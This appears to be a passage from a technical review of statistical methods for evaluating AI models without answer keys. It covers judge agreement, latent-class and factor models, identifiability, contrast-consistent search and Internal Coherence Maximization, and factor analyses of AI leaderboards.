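|---|---|---|---|---|---|
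| A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| B | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1.95 | 2.25 |

Model A is better if the judge is perfect, and model B is better if the judge grades half of the good answers as fair and makes no other mistakes. Both explanations fit the grades exactly, and in both the judge treats the two models alike, so the grades alone can't show which model is better. This is a good reason to prefer pass/fail grading when there is no answer key, although pass/fail grading loses information about how good the passing answers are.

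### What logic alone rules out

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) determines which evaluations are arithmetically possible given the judges' responses, without using a probability model. If two judges disagree on a question, they cannot both be perfect. If they agree on everything, no evaluation is ruled out, since they might both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

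Suppose a judge labels ten items as A or B. An evaluation consists of the number of items that are truly A, the number of those that the judge labelled correctly, and the number of true B items that it labelled correctly. Before anyone sees the responses, 286 combinations of these numbers are possible. If the judge answered A four times and B six times, it can't have more than four correct As or six correct Bs, and these two limits leave 210 combinations.

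The number of true As must also equal the number the judge correctly labelled A plus the number it mislabelled B. Between zero and four of the judge's A labels may be correct, and between zero and six of its B labels, so 5 × 7 = 35 evaluations remain. These still include every possible number of correct answers, from zero to ten.

A second judge makes the constraints more useful. If it answered A seven times, the two judges must have disagreed on at least three items. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so at least one judge made two or more mistakes.

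Corrada-Emmanuel uses such limits to build alarms that need no answer key. In one test, GPT-4 and the makers of a benchmark each compared 25 pairs of AI responses and judged the first better, the second better or the two tied. No answer key would have allowed both to exceed about 46% accuracy on all three verdicts, so an alarm set at 50% would have gone off. The lowest accuracy, measured against a key built from human experts' judgments, was GPT-4's 14% on ties.

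The alarm can't show which judge is at fault. It also doesn't go off if the judges make the same mistakes, which is when assuming their errors are independent would be most misleading.

### Several environments or interventions

The methods so far analyse a single population. Causal representation learning studies when an analyst can recover hidden variables, and the causal links among them, from data that those variables generate through an unknown transformation. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) states that this is impossible in general without extra supervision or enough diversity in the data, even if the hidden variables are independent. Data from different environments, such as before and after an intervention, can supply that diversity.

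The rotated loadings show why this helps. Suppose the variance of mathematical ability is 2 instead of 1 in a second population of AI models, and nothing else differs. The covariance between Algebra and Geometry doubles from 0.56 to 1.12, while History and Law stay as they were. Only one variance changes if we use the original factors, but with the rotated factors both variances rise to 1.5 and the factors now correlate at −0.33. An analyst who knows that only one factor changed can therefore reject the rotated version.

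Varici and colleagues prove how many interventions are enough to recover hidden variables. A hard intervention cuts a hidden variable off from its causes, whereas a soft one changes how the variable responds to them. If the observed data are linear combinations of the hidden variables, one hard intervention on each hidden variable identifies all the variables and their causal links. With one soft intervention on each, a recovered variable may still be mixed with its causes. For instance, if reasoning ability contributes to mathematical ability, the recovered "mathematics" variable could blend the two. If the data are a general nonlinear transformation of the hidden variables, two hard interventions on each variable are enough, together with data from before any intervention.

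These conditions are hard to meet in AI evaluation. Separating six capabilities under a linear transformation would require six populations of AI models, each with a change to a single capability, but further training seldom affects only one. The theorems also assume that the hidden variables determine the observed data exactly, whereas benchmark scores contain error.

Restrictions on which items depend on which skills can partly replace interventions. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, study skills that an individual either has or lacks and that may cause one another. They prove that the skills can be recovered only if each one affects at least three observed items and the items for one skill are not all among the items for another. They also give a sufficient condition, which requires at least two items that depend on one skill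 alone but doesn't require such items for every skill. The reading section of TOEFL, an English-language exam, meets this condition even though no item tests the skill "Synthesize and organize" alone.

Under that condition, the data determine the number of skills, which items depend on each skill and the response probabilities, but not the names or signs of the skills. They don't always determine the direction of causation. If there are only two skills and they are related, the data fit equally well whether the first causes the second or the reverse.

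## Trivial solutions, unstable fits and their remedies

The identifiability theorems assume that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the data and always finds the best-fitting parameters. In practice, analysts have data from a few dozen or a few hundred AI models, and use an algorithm that stops when its criterion no longer improves. The solution may be trivial, meaning that it satisfies the criterion but carries no information about the intended construct. Or it may be unstable, meaning that a slightly different set of AI models would have given a very different solution.

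### Empty, duplicate and reversed classes

If two latent classes are enough to explain the data, a third can shrink to a share of zero, where its response probabilities can take any values, or become a copy of one of the other two. Neither outcome changes the likelihood. Fitting the model from several random starting points reveals the problem, because the fit stays the same while the estimates for the third class differ each time. The remedy is to drop that class.

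EM can also produce duplicates when two real classes exist. Suppose the analyst in the earlier example, with 1,000 AI models and three items, starts both classes with a pass probability of 0.6. Every AI model then belongs to class A with probability 0.5, whatever its results, and the next step gives both classes the overall pass rate, which is again 0.6. The algorithm has converged, but its solution predicts that 21.6% of the AI models pass all three items, when 37.8% actually do. Starting the two classes with different pass probabilities avoids this.

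Other classes are nearly empty because they really are rare. If only four of 200 answers are wrong, a judge's error rate on wrong answers depends on four cases, and changing one verdict moves it by 25 percentage points. A prior can keep such an estimate away from 0 and 1, but most of the information then comes from the prior. Collecting more wrong answers is better. (If judges' errors may depend on one another, more data doesn't help either, since two classes with identical response frequencies can then fit anything.)

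Reversed labels are easier to fix. The three judges in the earlier example could have been mostly right or mostly wrong, and a few items with known answers would show which. If the correct version of a classifier is right 70% of the time, it will score higher than its reverse on 11 labelled items with probability 0.92.

### Negative unique variances

A benchmark's uniqueness is a variance, so its true value can't be negative, but its estimate can. Factor analysts call this a Heywood case. In the three-benchmark example, the correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 gave a squared loading of 0.81 for benchmark 1. If sampling error lowered the last correlation to 0.44, the calculation would become

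$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.44} = 1.03,$$

so the factor would explain 103% of the benchmark's variance and leave a uniqueness of −0.03.

An error of this size is quite likely in a small table. The standard error of a correlation $r$ among $N$ unrelated AI models is approximately

$$\frac{1 - r^2}{\sqrt{N-1}},$$

which is 0.13 for a correlation of 0.56 and 29 models. If the other two correlations stay the same, the uniqueness becomes negative once the third falls below 0.45, which is less than one standard error away.

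Some programs prevent a negative uniqueness by setting a lower bound of zero. If the estimate for benchmark 1 reaches that bound, its loading is 1 and the factor scores are identical to the scores on benchmark 1. A "general ability" reported from this fit is therefore just the benchmark 1 score under another name.

*Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes* (Jung, Seo and Park, 2020) measured how often such failures occur by simulating data from known structures with a general factor and several group factors. Ordinary least-squares factor analysis gave improper solutions in about 80% of samples of 10 cases and 20% of samples of 20, but in none of the samples of 30 or 50. The paper's regularised method never produced an improper solution in these simulations. It starts from rough estimates of the uniquenesses and multiplies them all by one number, so it estimates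 only that number instead of a separate uniqueness for every benchmark. This assumes that the rough estimates are in the right proportions. A Heywood case can also be a sign that the model has too many factors, and regularisation would then remove the Heywood case without correcting the model.

### Discriminations that grow without limit

In an item response model, the equivalent problem occurs when an item splits the AI models perfectly, so that every model above some ability passes and every model below it fails. Suppose the split is at ability 0 and the nearest AI models have abilities of 0.2 and −0.2. With a discrimination of 1.5, the model at 0.2 passes with probability 0.57. With a discrimination of 10 the probability is 0.88, and with 50 it is over 0.9999. The fit keeps improving as the curve approaches a vertical step, so no finite discrimination is best. (If every AI model passes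 an item, its difficulty similarly goes to minus infinity.)

Perfect splits are more likely to occur by chance when there are few AI models. They matter most when an analyst uses the estimates to build a short test. An item's information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so the analyst will tend to pick the items whose discrimination estimates are most inflated by chance.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether high discrimination estimates hold up across different sets of AI models. They randomly split their models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and measured how much of their discrimination the 25 most discriminating items in one half retained in the other. Averaged over ten splits, the items retained only 28% on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. When the researchers added a log-normal prior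 on discriminations and a normal prior on intercepts, which make extreme values less probable, retention rose to 68% and 76%.

Higher retention is not always better, because a prior strong enough to make every discrimination equal would give 100% retention but remove all the differences between items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, which suggests that the priors mainly corrected extreme values. The halves also weren't fully independent, because random splits can put AI models from the same family in both halves (36 of the 192 were Qwen models). Retention might therefore be lower in a new family.

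More flexible statistical models made the instability worse. The four-parameter model extends the three-parameter model by letting even very able AI models sometimes fail an easy item. Its maximum likelihood can never be lower, because it includes the three-parameter model as a special case. But on several benchmarks its fitted likelihood was lower, so the algorithm had failed to find the maximum. These fits estimated up to about 5,000 parameters from about 170 response patterns. Comparing the likelihoods of nested models is an easy check for failed fits.

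### Contrast-consistent search

Some methods try to identify true statements by requiring only that the answers be logically consistent. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early example, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS uses a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of its answers.

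CCS turns each yes-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations followed by a logistic curve, gives each statement a probability of being true. If these probabilities are $p^+$ for the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ for the "No" statement, training minimises the average of

$$[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

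The first term, the consistency loss, is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero if at least one statement has probability 0.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could minimise the consistency loss alone by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or the confidence loss alone by calling every statement false. Adding the two losses rules out both solutions, but a probe that answers "Yes" to every question still minimises the sum, since $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ makes both losses zero.

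Burns and colleagues excluded that solution by normalising the activations. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" statement's activation, and did the same for the "No" statements. The weighted sums then have the same average in both groups, so the probe cannot put every "Yes" statement on one side and every "No" statement on the other.

The loss also doesn't determine which side is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues compared both labellings with the answer key and reported the better one, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would have counted as 70% accurate. Measured this way, CCS averaged 71.2% across ten datasets and five language models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The paper also describes a way to settle the direction without labels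 in principle, using conjunctions. (Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement.)

### Features other than truth

The main objection to CCS is that many features of a text are as consistent as truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any division of questions into two groups, whether by topic, by length or at random, can achieve zero loss. Let $h$ be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both losses are zero.

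Their second theorem shows that an analyst can reverse a probe's answers to any chosen questions without changing a symmetrised version of the CCS loss. This ambiguity is much larger than in the Dawid-Skene model, where the labels can only be reversed for all items at once. It arises because the CCS loss is a sum over separate questions, and only the restriction to a single linear probe connects them.

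The theorems don't show that a linear probe could represent every such division, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting features to real data. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

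The researchers then replaced the random words with a more realistic distraction, the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted what Alice thought of each review rather than whether it was positive. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general position without giving her opinion of each text, but almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the affected topic.

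These results suggest that the methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. In the original datasets, truth was often prominent enough for the methods to find it. Principal component analysis of the differences between paired activations did about 97–98% as well as CCS on those datasets without using a consistency loss. Factor analysis has a similar weakness, since the strongest factor in a leaderboard might only reflect the size of the AI models.

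*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs of statements into clusters by their activations and normalising each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", subtracting each cluster's average removes that difference. But the method depends on the clusters capturing the distraction and not the truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

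Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to the objection with an objective that links the items to one another. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels $D$ that maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the method adds up the log probabilities that a language model gives to each example's label when shown all the other labelled examples. This rules out arbitrary labels, which the model couldn't infer from one another. $\mathcal{I}$ counts contradictions, such as judging response A better than B and B better than A. It guards against giving every item the same label, which would make each label easy to predict.

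The contradiction count alone can be too weak to rule out a useless labelling. Suppose four claims state that A beats B, B beats A, C beats D and D beats C. If every claim is labelled "True" and the model predicts each label with probability 0.95, $\mathcal{P}$ is $4\ln 0.95 = -0.21$. Each of the two contradictory pairs counts twice, so $\mathcal{I}$ is 4. With $\alpha = 50$, the researchers' starting value, $U$ is −14.3. The correct labels contain no contradictions, but if the model predicts each one with probability 0.9, $U$ is −21.1, which is lower than the score for labelling every claim "True".

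Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then adds or revises one label at a time. Whenever two labels contradict, it chooses the consistent alternative with the highest $U$. It accepts every change that raises $U$ and occasionally one that lowers it, to escape a poor starting point.

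Without the consistency requirement, the search rarely gave every example the same label on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but it almost always did on Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless.

With the requirement in place, a model trained on ICM's labels reached 77.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, training on ICM's labels reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from single human annotators. ICM does not need an answer key to determine which label means correct, because its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the language model has already learned.

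Mutual predictability still favours concepts that are prominent in the language model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with poem quality. The objective cannot recover an unusual construct, even if its labels would be perfectly coherent.

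*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, gives reasons to discount some of the results. It points out that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the answer key, since it required two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their true labels matched. A model that recognised one obviously false answer could therefore label the others correctly without knowing anything about them.

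They also found that prompts containing examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from showing the model what the task looked like. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels, and the method is meant for cases where there are none.

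Training a language model on majority agreement can also settle on a trivial solution. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. According to *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026), such training can converge on popular wrong answers and make the model's responses less varied. At the extreme, a model that always gave the same wrong answer would always be rewarded.

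Du and colleagues take a second vote after temporarily lowering the probability of the model's most common responses, and choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. An answer with 60% of the first vote and 10% of the second scores 0.17, so it loses to one with 30% and 40%, which scores 0.34. Training one 8-billion-parameter model with answers chosen this way gave an average accuracy of 50.9% on eight benchmarks, up from 50.2% with majority-vote training. Training with the answer key gave 53.5%, so the second vote closed only part of the gap.

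### The stress tests of February 2026

Most of the favourable results came from datasets with equal numbers of true and false items, clear answers and no strong distractions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages one at a time. They tested CCS, principal components, probes trained on easy labelled tasks, and bootstrapping, a relative of ICM that needs less compute and uses a model's predictions as the examples in its next prompt.

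For the distractions, they took pairs of right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and altered one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt included a character who agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Given a set of political statements, every method except ensembles of principal components sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct.

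Unbalanced data affected the methods less predictably. Normalisation should fail if every solution in the training set is correct, because every "Yes" statement is then true and every "No" statement false. Subtracting each group's average would therefore remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". CCS and principal components did become much worse when every training solution was correct. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but there they did as well as usual or better. The researchers call this surprising, and it suggests that this explanation of normalisation is incomplete.

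They also tested how well methods detected malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. No method that used these sets had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained only on easy labelled comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

To test how methods handle unanswerable items, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value statements. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value statements. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be 50% if a method were equally confident about both. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong solutions with an AUC above 0.8, so high confidence was little evidence that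 a question had an answer.

Combining several probes or adding labelled easy tasks helped in some of these tests, but not reliably. The results also somewhat overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because Canavan and colleagues used the answer key to choose the probes' direction. They didn't test ICM itself. Although some of the datasets are artificial, the tests show that success on a clean benchmark is weak evidence for success on unlabelled data, where nobody would notice a failure.

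### How many AI models a factor analysis needs

For factor models, the main cause of instability is having too few AI models for the strength of the loadings. The formula for the standard error of a correlation shows why. If two benchmarks have equal loadings on a single factor, their correlation is the square of the loading:

| Loading of each benchmark | Correlation | Standard error, 29 AI models | Standard error, 200 AI models |
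|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With loadings of 0.40 and 29 AI models, the error is larger than the correlation, but with loadings of 0.90 it is small enough for a rough analysis.

Extra benchmarks also help, since each one adds several correlations but only one loading per factor. So no single minimum sample size suits every study. *Sample size in factor analysis* confirmed with artificial data that the sample needed depends on the communalities and on how many variables define each factor, and that common rules of thumb are not valid.

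Preacher and MacCallum (2002), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research*, found that they could recover the true structure adequately from small samples if communalities were high, few factors were retained and the factor model was nearly correct. Leaderboards often meet the first condition, because many benchmarks correlate strongly. It is harder to know in advance whether they meet the other two.

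Separating a general factor from narrower ones takes more data. *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* simulated this structure and recovered the loadings on the group factors well with 500 or more cases, but underestimated them with 200 or fewer, so small samples are likely to make specific abilities look weaker than they are. The underestimation was worse when some variables also depended on a second group factor and the fitted model ignored these cross-loadings. Benchmarks often need several skills, so their scores could plausibly have cross-loadings too.

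Jung and colleagues compared their regularised method with ordinary least squares in samples of 10 to 50. Regularisation helped most when loadings were low, when there were few group factors, or when each factor had four variables instead of eight. They discarded improper solutions before comparing accuracy, so ordinary least squares would do worse in practice than in their comparison.

All these simulations drew independent cases, so their sample sizes are optimistic for leaderboards with many related AI models.

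### When measures of recovery give false positives

Simulations are only as informative as the measure that compares the estimates with the truth. Jung and colleagues used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which for one factor with true loadings $a_j$ and estimated loadings $b_j$ is

$$\frac{\sum_j a_jb_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 \sum_j b_j^2}}.$$

If the true loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and the estimates are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the estimates rank the benchmarks in reverse order, but the coefficient is still 0.94. Any two columns of positive loadings of similar size will have a high coefficient, so it is a lenient test for a general factor.

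Researchers also usually rotate the estimated loadings towards the true ones before calculating the coefficient. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method finds the right factors up to rotation, but it doesn't test whether an analyst without the true loadings would have chosen the right rotation.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a popular measure in causal representation learning. MCC pairs each estimated variable with a different true one, choosing the pairs that correlate most strongly, then averages the absolute correlations. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the method has recovered each true variable separately.

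That interpretation fails if the true variables are correlated. Suppose one estimate is 60% mathematics and 40% history, and the other is 40% mathematics and 60% history. If the two abilities are uncorrelated, MCC is 0.83. If they correlate at 0.9, as abilities of AI models might, MCC rises to 0.98 even though the estimates are blended in the same proportions. More data doesn't remove this error. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for such estimates as the correlation approaches 1.

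MCC also leaves out variables that a method fails to find, because it averages only over matched pairs. In their simulations, a method that recovered only one of ten independent variables had a perfect score.

With few cases, even pure noise can score well. A chance correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ cases, but MCC selects the largest correlations among many candidates. With $m$ candidates, the expected score is roughly

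$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}},$$

or 0.33 for five candidate factors and 29 AI models. Joshi and colleagues report a much higher score of 0.83 for noise in one simulation with half as many candidates as cases. Their approximation can't exceed 0.61 at that ratio, so the exact figure needs some caution, but both point to a substantial false score in small samples.

Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring random estimates the same way and reporting the result as a baseline. This corrects for chance but not for correlated or missing variables. For those, researchers can score a deliberately blended estimate and check how well the estimates together predict each true variable, including any that MCC left unmatched.

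## How many capabilities factor analyses of leaderboards find

Factor analyses of AI leaderboards have reported between one and eight factors. They all find that AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, but they differ in how much structure they find beyond that tendency. The studies used different AI models, benchmarks and rules for keeping factors, which explains much of the difference.

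### Three factors and eight factors

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) carried out what Kearns calls the first factor analysis of language models' capabilities. They used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad set of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which finds the point where extra factors stop improving the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together they explained 82% of the variance.

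The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. The small sample is probably part of the reason, because $\chi^2$ tends to be too high when there are almost as many benchmarks as AI models. The researchers repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method and got nearly the same grouping of tasks, so the grouping doesn't depend much on the estimation method. However, both analyses used the same 29 models.

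A few of those models strongly influenced the results. Two versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while the other 27 models scored between −0.60 and 1.04. The two account for 78% of the variation in the published reasoning scores, so the reasoning factor may largely reflect the difference between two closely related models and the rest. One small InstructGPT model, with a score of −4.00, accounts for 56% of the variation in the language modelling scores.

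*From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors, the most of any analysis here, in the scores of 60 AI models on 44 tasks. It named them general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialised knowledge, social and ethical judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. Together they explain at least 62% of the variance in scores on every task.

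The study tested the stability of this result by refitting the factor model and measuring the angles between the old and new factors. An angle of 0° means the factors match, and 90° means they are unrelated. Five refits, each leaving out a random 30% of the AI models, gave average angles below 14°. Leaving out one task at a time gave angles of at most 2.4°. Refitting with six or seven factors instead of eight gave angles of 43° to 60°. With nine or ten factors, the original eight moved by at most 26°.

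These checks suggest that the overall solution doesn't depend on a single task or a few models. But the refits with fewer models or tasks still extracted eight factors, so they don't test whether the retention rule would choose eight again. The paper also applies a double standard by counting this stability in favour of the factors but against principal components, which also barely changed when models or tasks were left out.

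At least two of the eight factors look doubtful. The highest loading on the social and ethical judgment factor is only 0.38. With 60 AI models, chance alone would make the largest of 44 correlations about 0.32, so this factor could be noise. On the instruction-following factor, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean and alone accounts for nearly half of the variation in scores.

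The study then compared its factors with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across the 13 AI models on both lists, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. With so few models, a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86, so the comparison does not particularly support using eight factors. The paper argues that Arena voters reward some skills, such as confident recall, and overlook others, such as precision. That is plausible, but it makes Arena a weak test, because any factor that doesn't match the votes could be a skill that voters overlook.

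### One dominant factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started from 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, partly by comparing the models' names, which left 591 models. They built 12 tests from four benchmarks. Based on a leading theory of human intelligence, they expected the tests to reflect four abilities and a general factor behind them.

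That second-order model failed because it gave negative variances for two of the four abilities. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. Its Tucker-Lewis index, a fit index similar to CFI, was 0.814, below the researchers' threshold of 0.95. An exploratory model with two factors reached only 0.870. The researchers settled on a bifactor model in which all 12 tests load on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also share a group factor. They also allowed the errors of three pairs of tests to correlate. This model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089, and its general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

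The researchers revised the model on the same data until it fitted, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a structure chosen in advance. The general factor is better supported, because the 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the results were very similar when looser filters kept 1,599 or 2,415 AI models.

Other authors disagree about how many factors this result contains. Kearns describes it as a two-factor model, while the *ADELE technical blog*, which is about a method for rating the abilities that tasks demand, cites it as finding only one general factor.

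*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed newer data from 156 AI models on ten benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and work as an agent. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper gives no fit index. High loadings on one factor don't rule out smaller groups of related benchmarks, as Ilić and Gignac's results on 12 tests showed.

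Component analyses have also found one dominant dimension, though their percentages of variance aren't comparable with those from factor analyses. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance across 19 AI models and five benchmarks. The second accounted for about 7% and separated GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics from coding and school mathematics.

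Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he interprets as evidence of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. But removing this component would produce an average of about −0.25 anyway, because it weights the five benchmarks almost equally, which forces each AI model's remainders to add up to roughly zero. The two clearly positive correlations, between GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics and between coding and school mathematics, are more interesting, but they come from only 19 models.

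*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers a broader set of benchmarks. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It contrasted tests of AI agents, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, with tests of vision and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. The five AI models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

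Epoch AI filled the many blank cells in this table with averages from the five most similar AI models, which can exaggerate existing patterns. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably often other Claude models, so filling cells this way could strengthen the second component as well as the first.

| Study | AI models | Benchmarks or tests | Rule for the number of dimensions | Result |
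|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three factors, 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | General factor with 65.6% of variance, plus one group factor |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor, 75% of variance |
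| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule | One component, 90% of variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Parallel analysis | One component with about half the variance, and a borderline second |

### The retention rule and the shape of the table

Different retention rules can keep different numbers of factors from the same data. In Ilić and Gignac's study, parallel analysis supported one factor, while the fit indices supported more. The 85% requirement in *From Benchmarks to Skills* would have kept at least two factors in Haznitrama and colleagues' data, because their single factor explained only 75% of the variance.

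*From Benchmarks to Skills* might also have kept fewer than eight factors with parallel analysis. In a same-sized table of pure noise, the eighth-largest eigenvalue would be about 1.9, well above Kaiser's threshold of 1.

However, parallel analysis can keep too few factors when there is a strong general one. The general factor accounts for most of the variance and leaves little for the others. The random tables have no general factor, so their later eigenvalues are too high to be a fair threshold for the smaller real factors. Ilić and Gignac cite research in which parallel analysis picked the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time, so its result of one factor is less decisive than it looks.

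The studies also differ greatly in how many AI models they include per benchmark. Burnell and colleagues had 1.1 and found three factors, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* had 1.4 and found eight. Haznitrama and colleagues had 16 and Ilić and Gignac had 49, and both studies found one dominant factor. A low ratio makes chance correlations larger, and some rules for choosing the number of factors then wrongly count them as factors.

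The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because the studies with low ratios also had more varied tasks, and Kearns's five-factor model had a ratio of 231. Although more data can remove factors that reflect noise, it can also reveal small factors that are real.

### Differences in quality, floors and ceilings

A general factor looks stronger when the AI models differ more in overall quality. Suppose a shared ability accounts for 90% of the variance in each of two benchmarks, so that they correlate at 0.90. If an analyst studies a narrower group of AI models, in which the standard deviation of that ability is half as large, the shared variance falls from 0.90 to 0.225. The variance specific to each benchmark stays at 0.10. The correlation is then

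$$\frac{0.225}{0.225 + 0.10} = 0.69,$$

although the benchmarks depend on the ability exactly as before.

Leaderboards often include models released over several years of rapid progress. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore strengthens the general component, but the component remains large without it.

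Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its table of benchmark correlations, where the median rank correlation is 0.73. One benchmark in the table, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor has weakened in recent models. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for those released after that. But the last figure comes from only four models. If four models were scored on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for a little over 60% of the variance on average, by chance. The decline could be real, since developers have begun to train models specifically for reasoning, but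 these data can't establish it.

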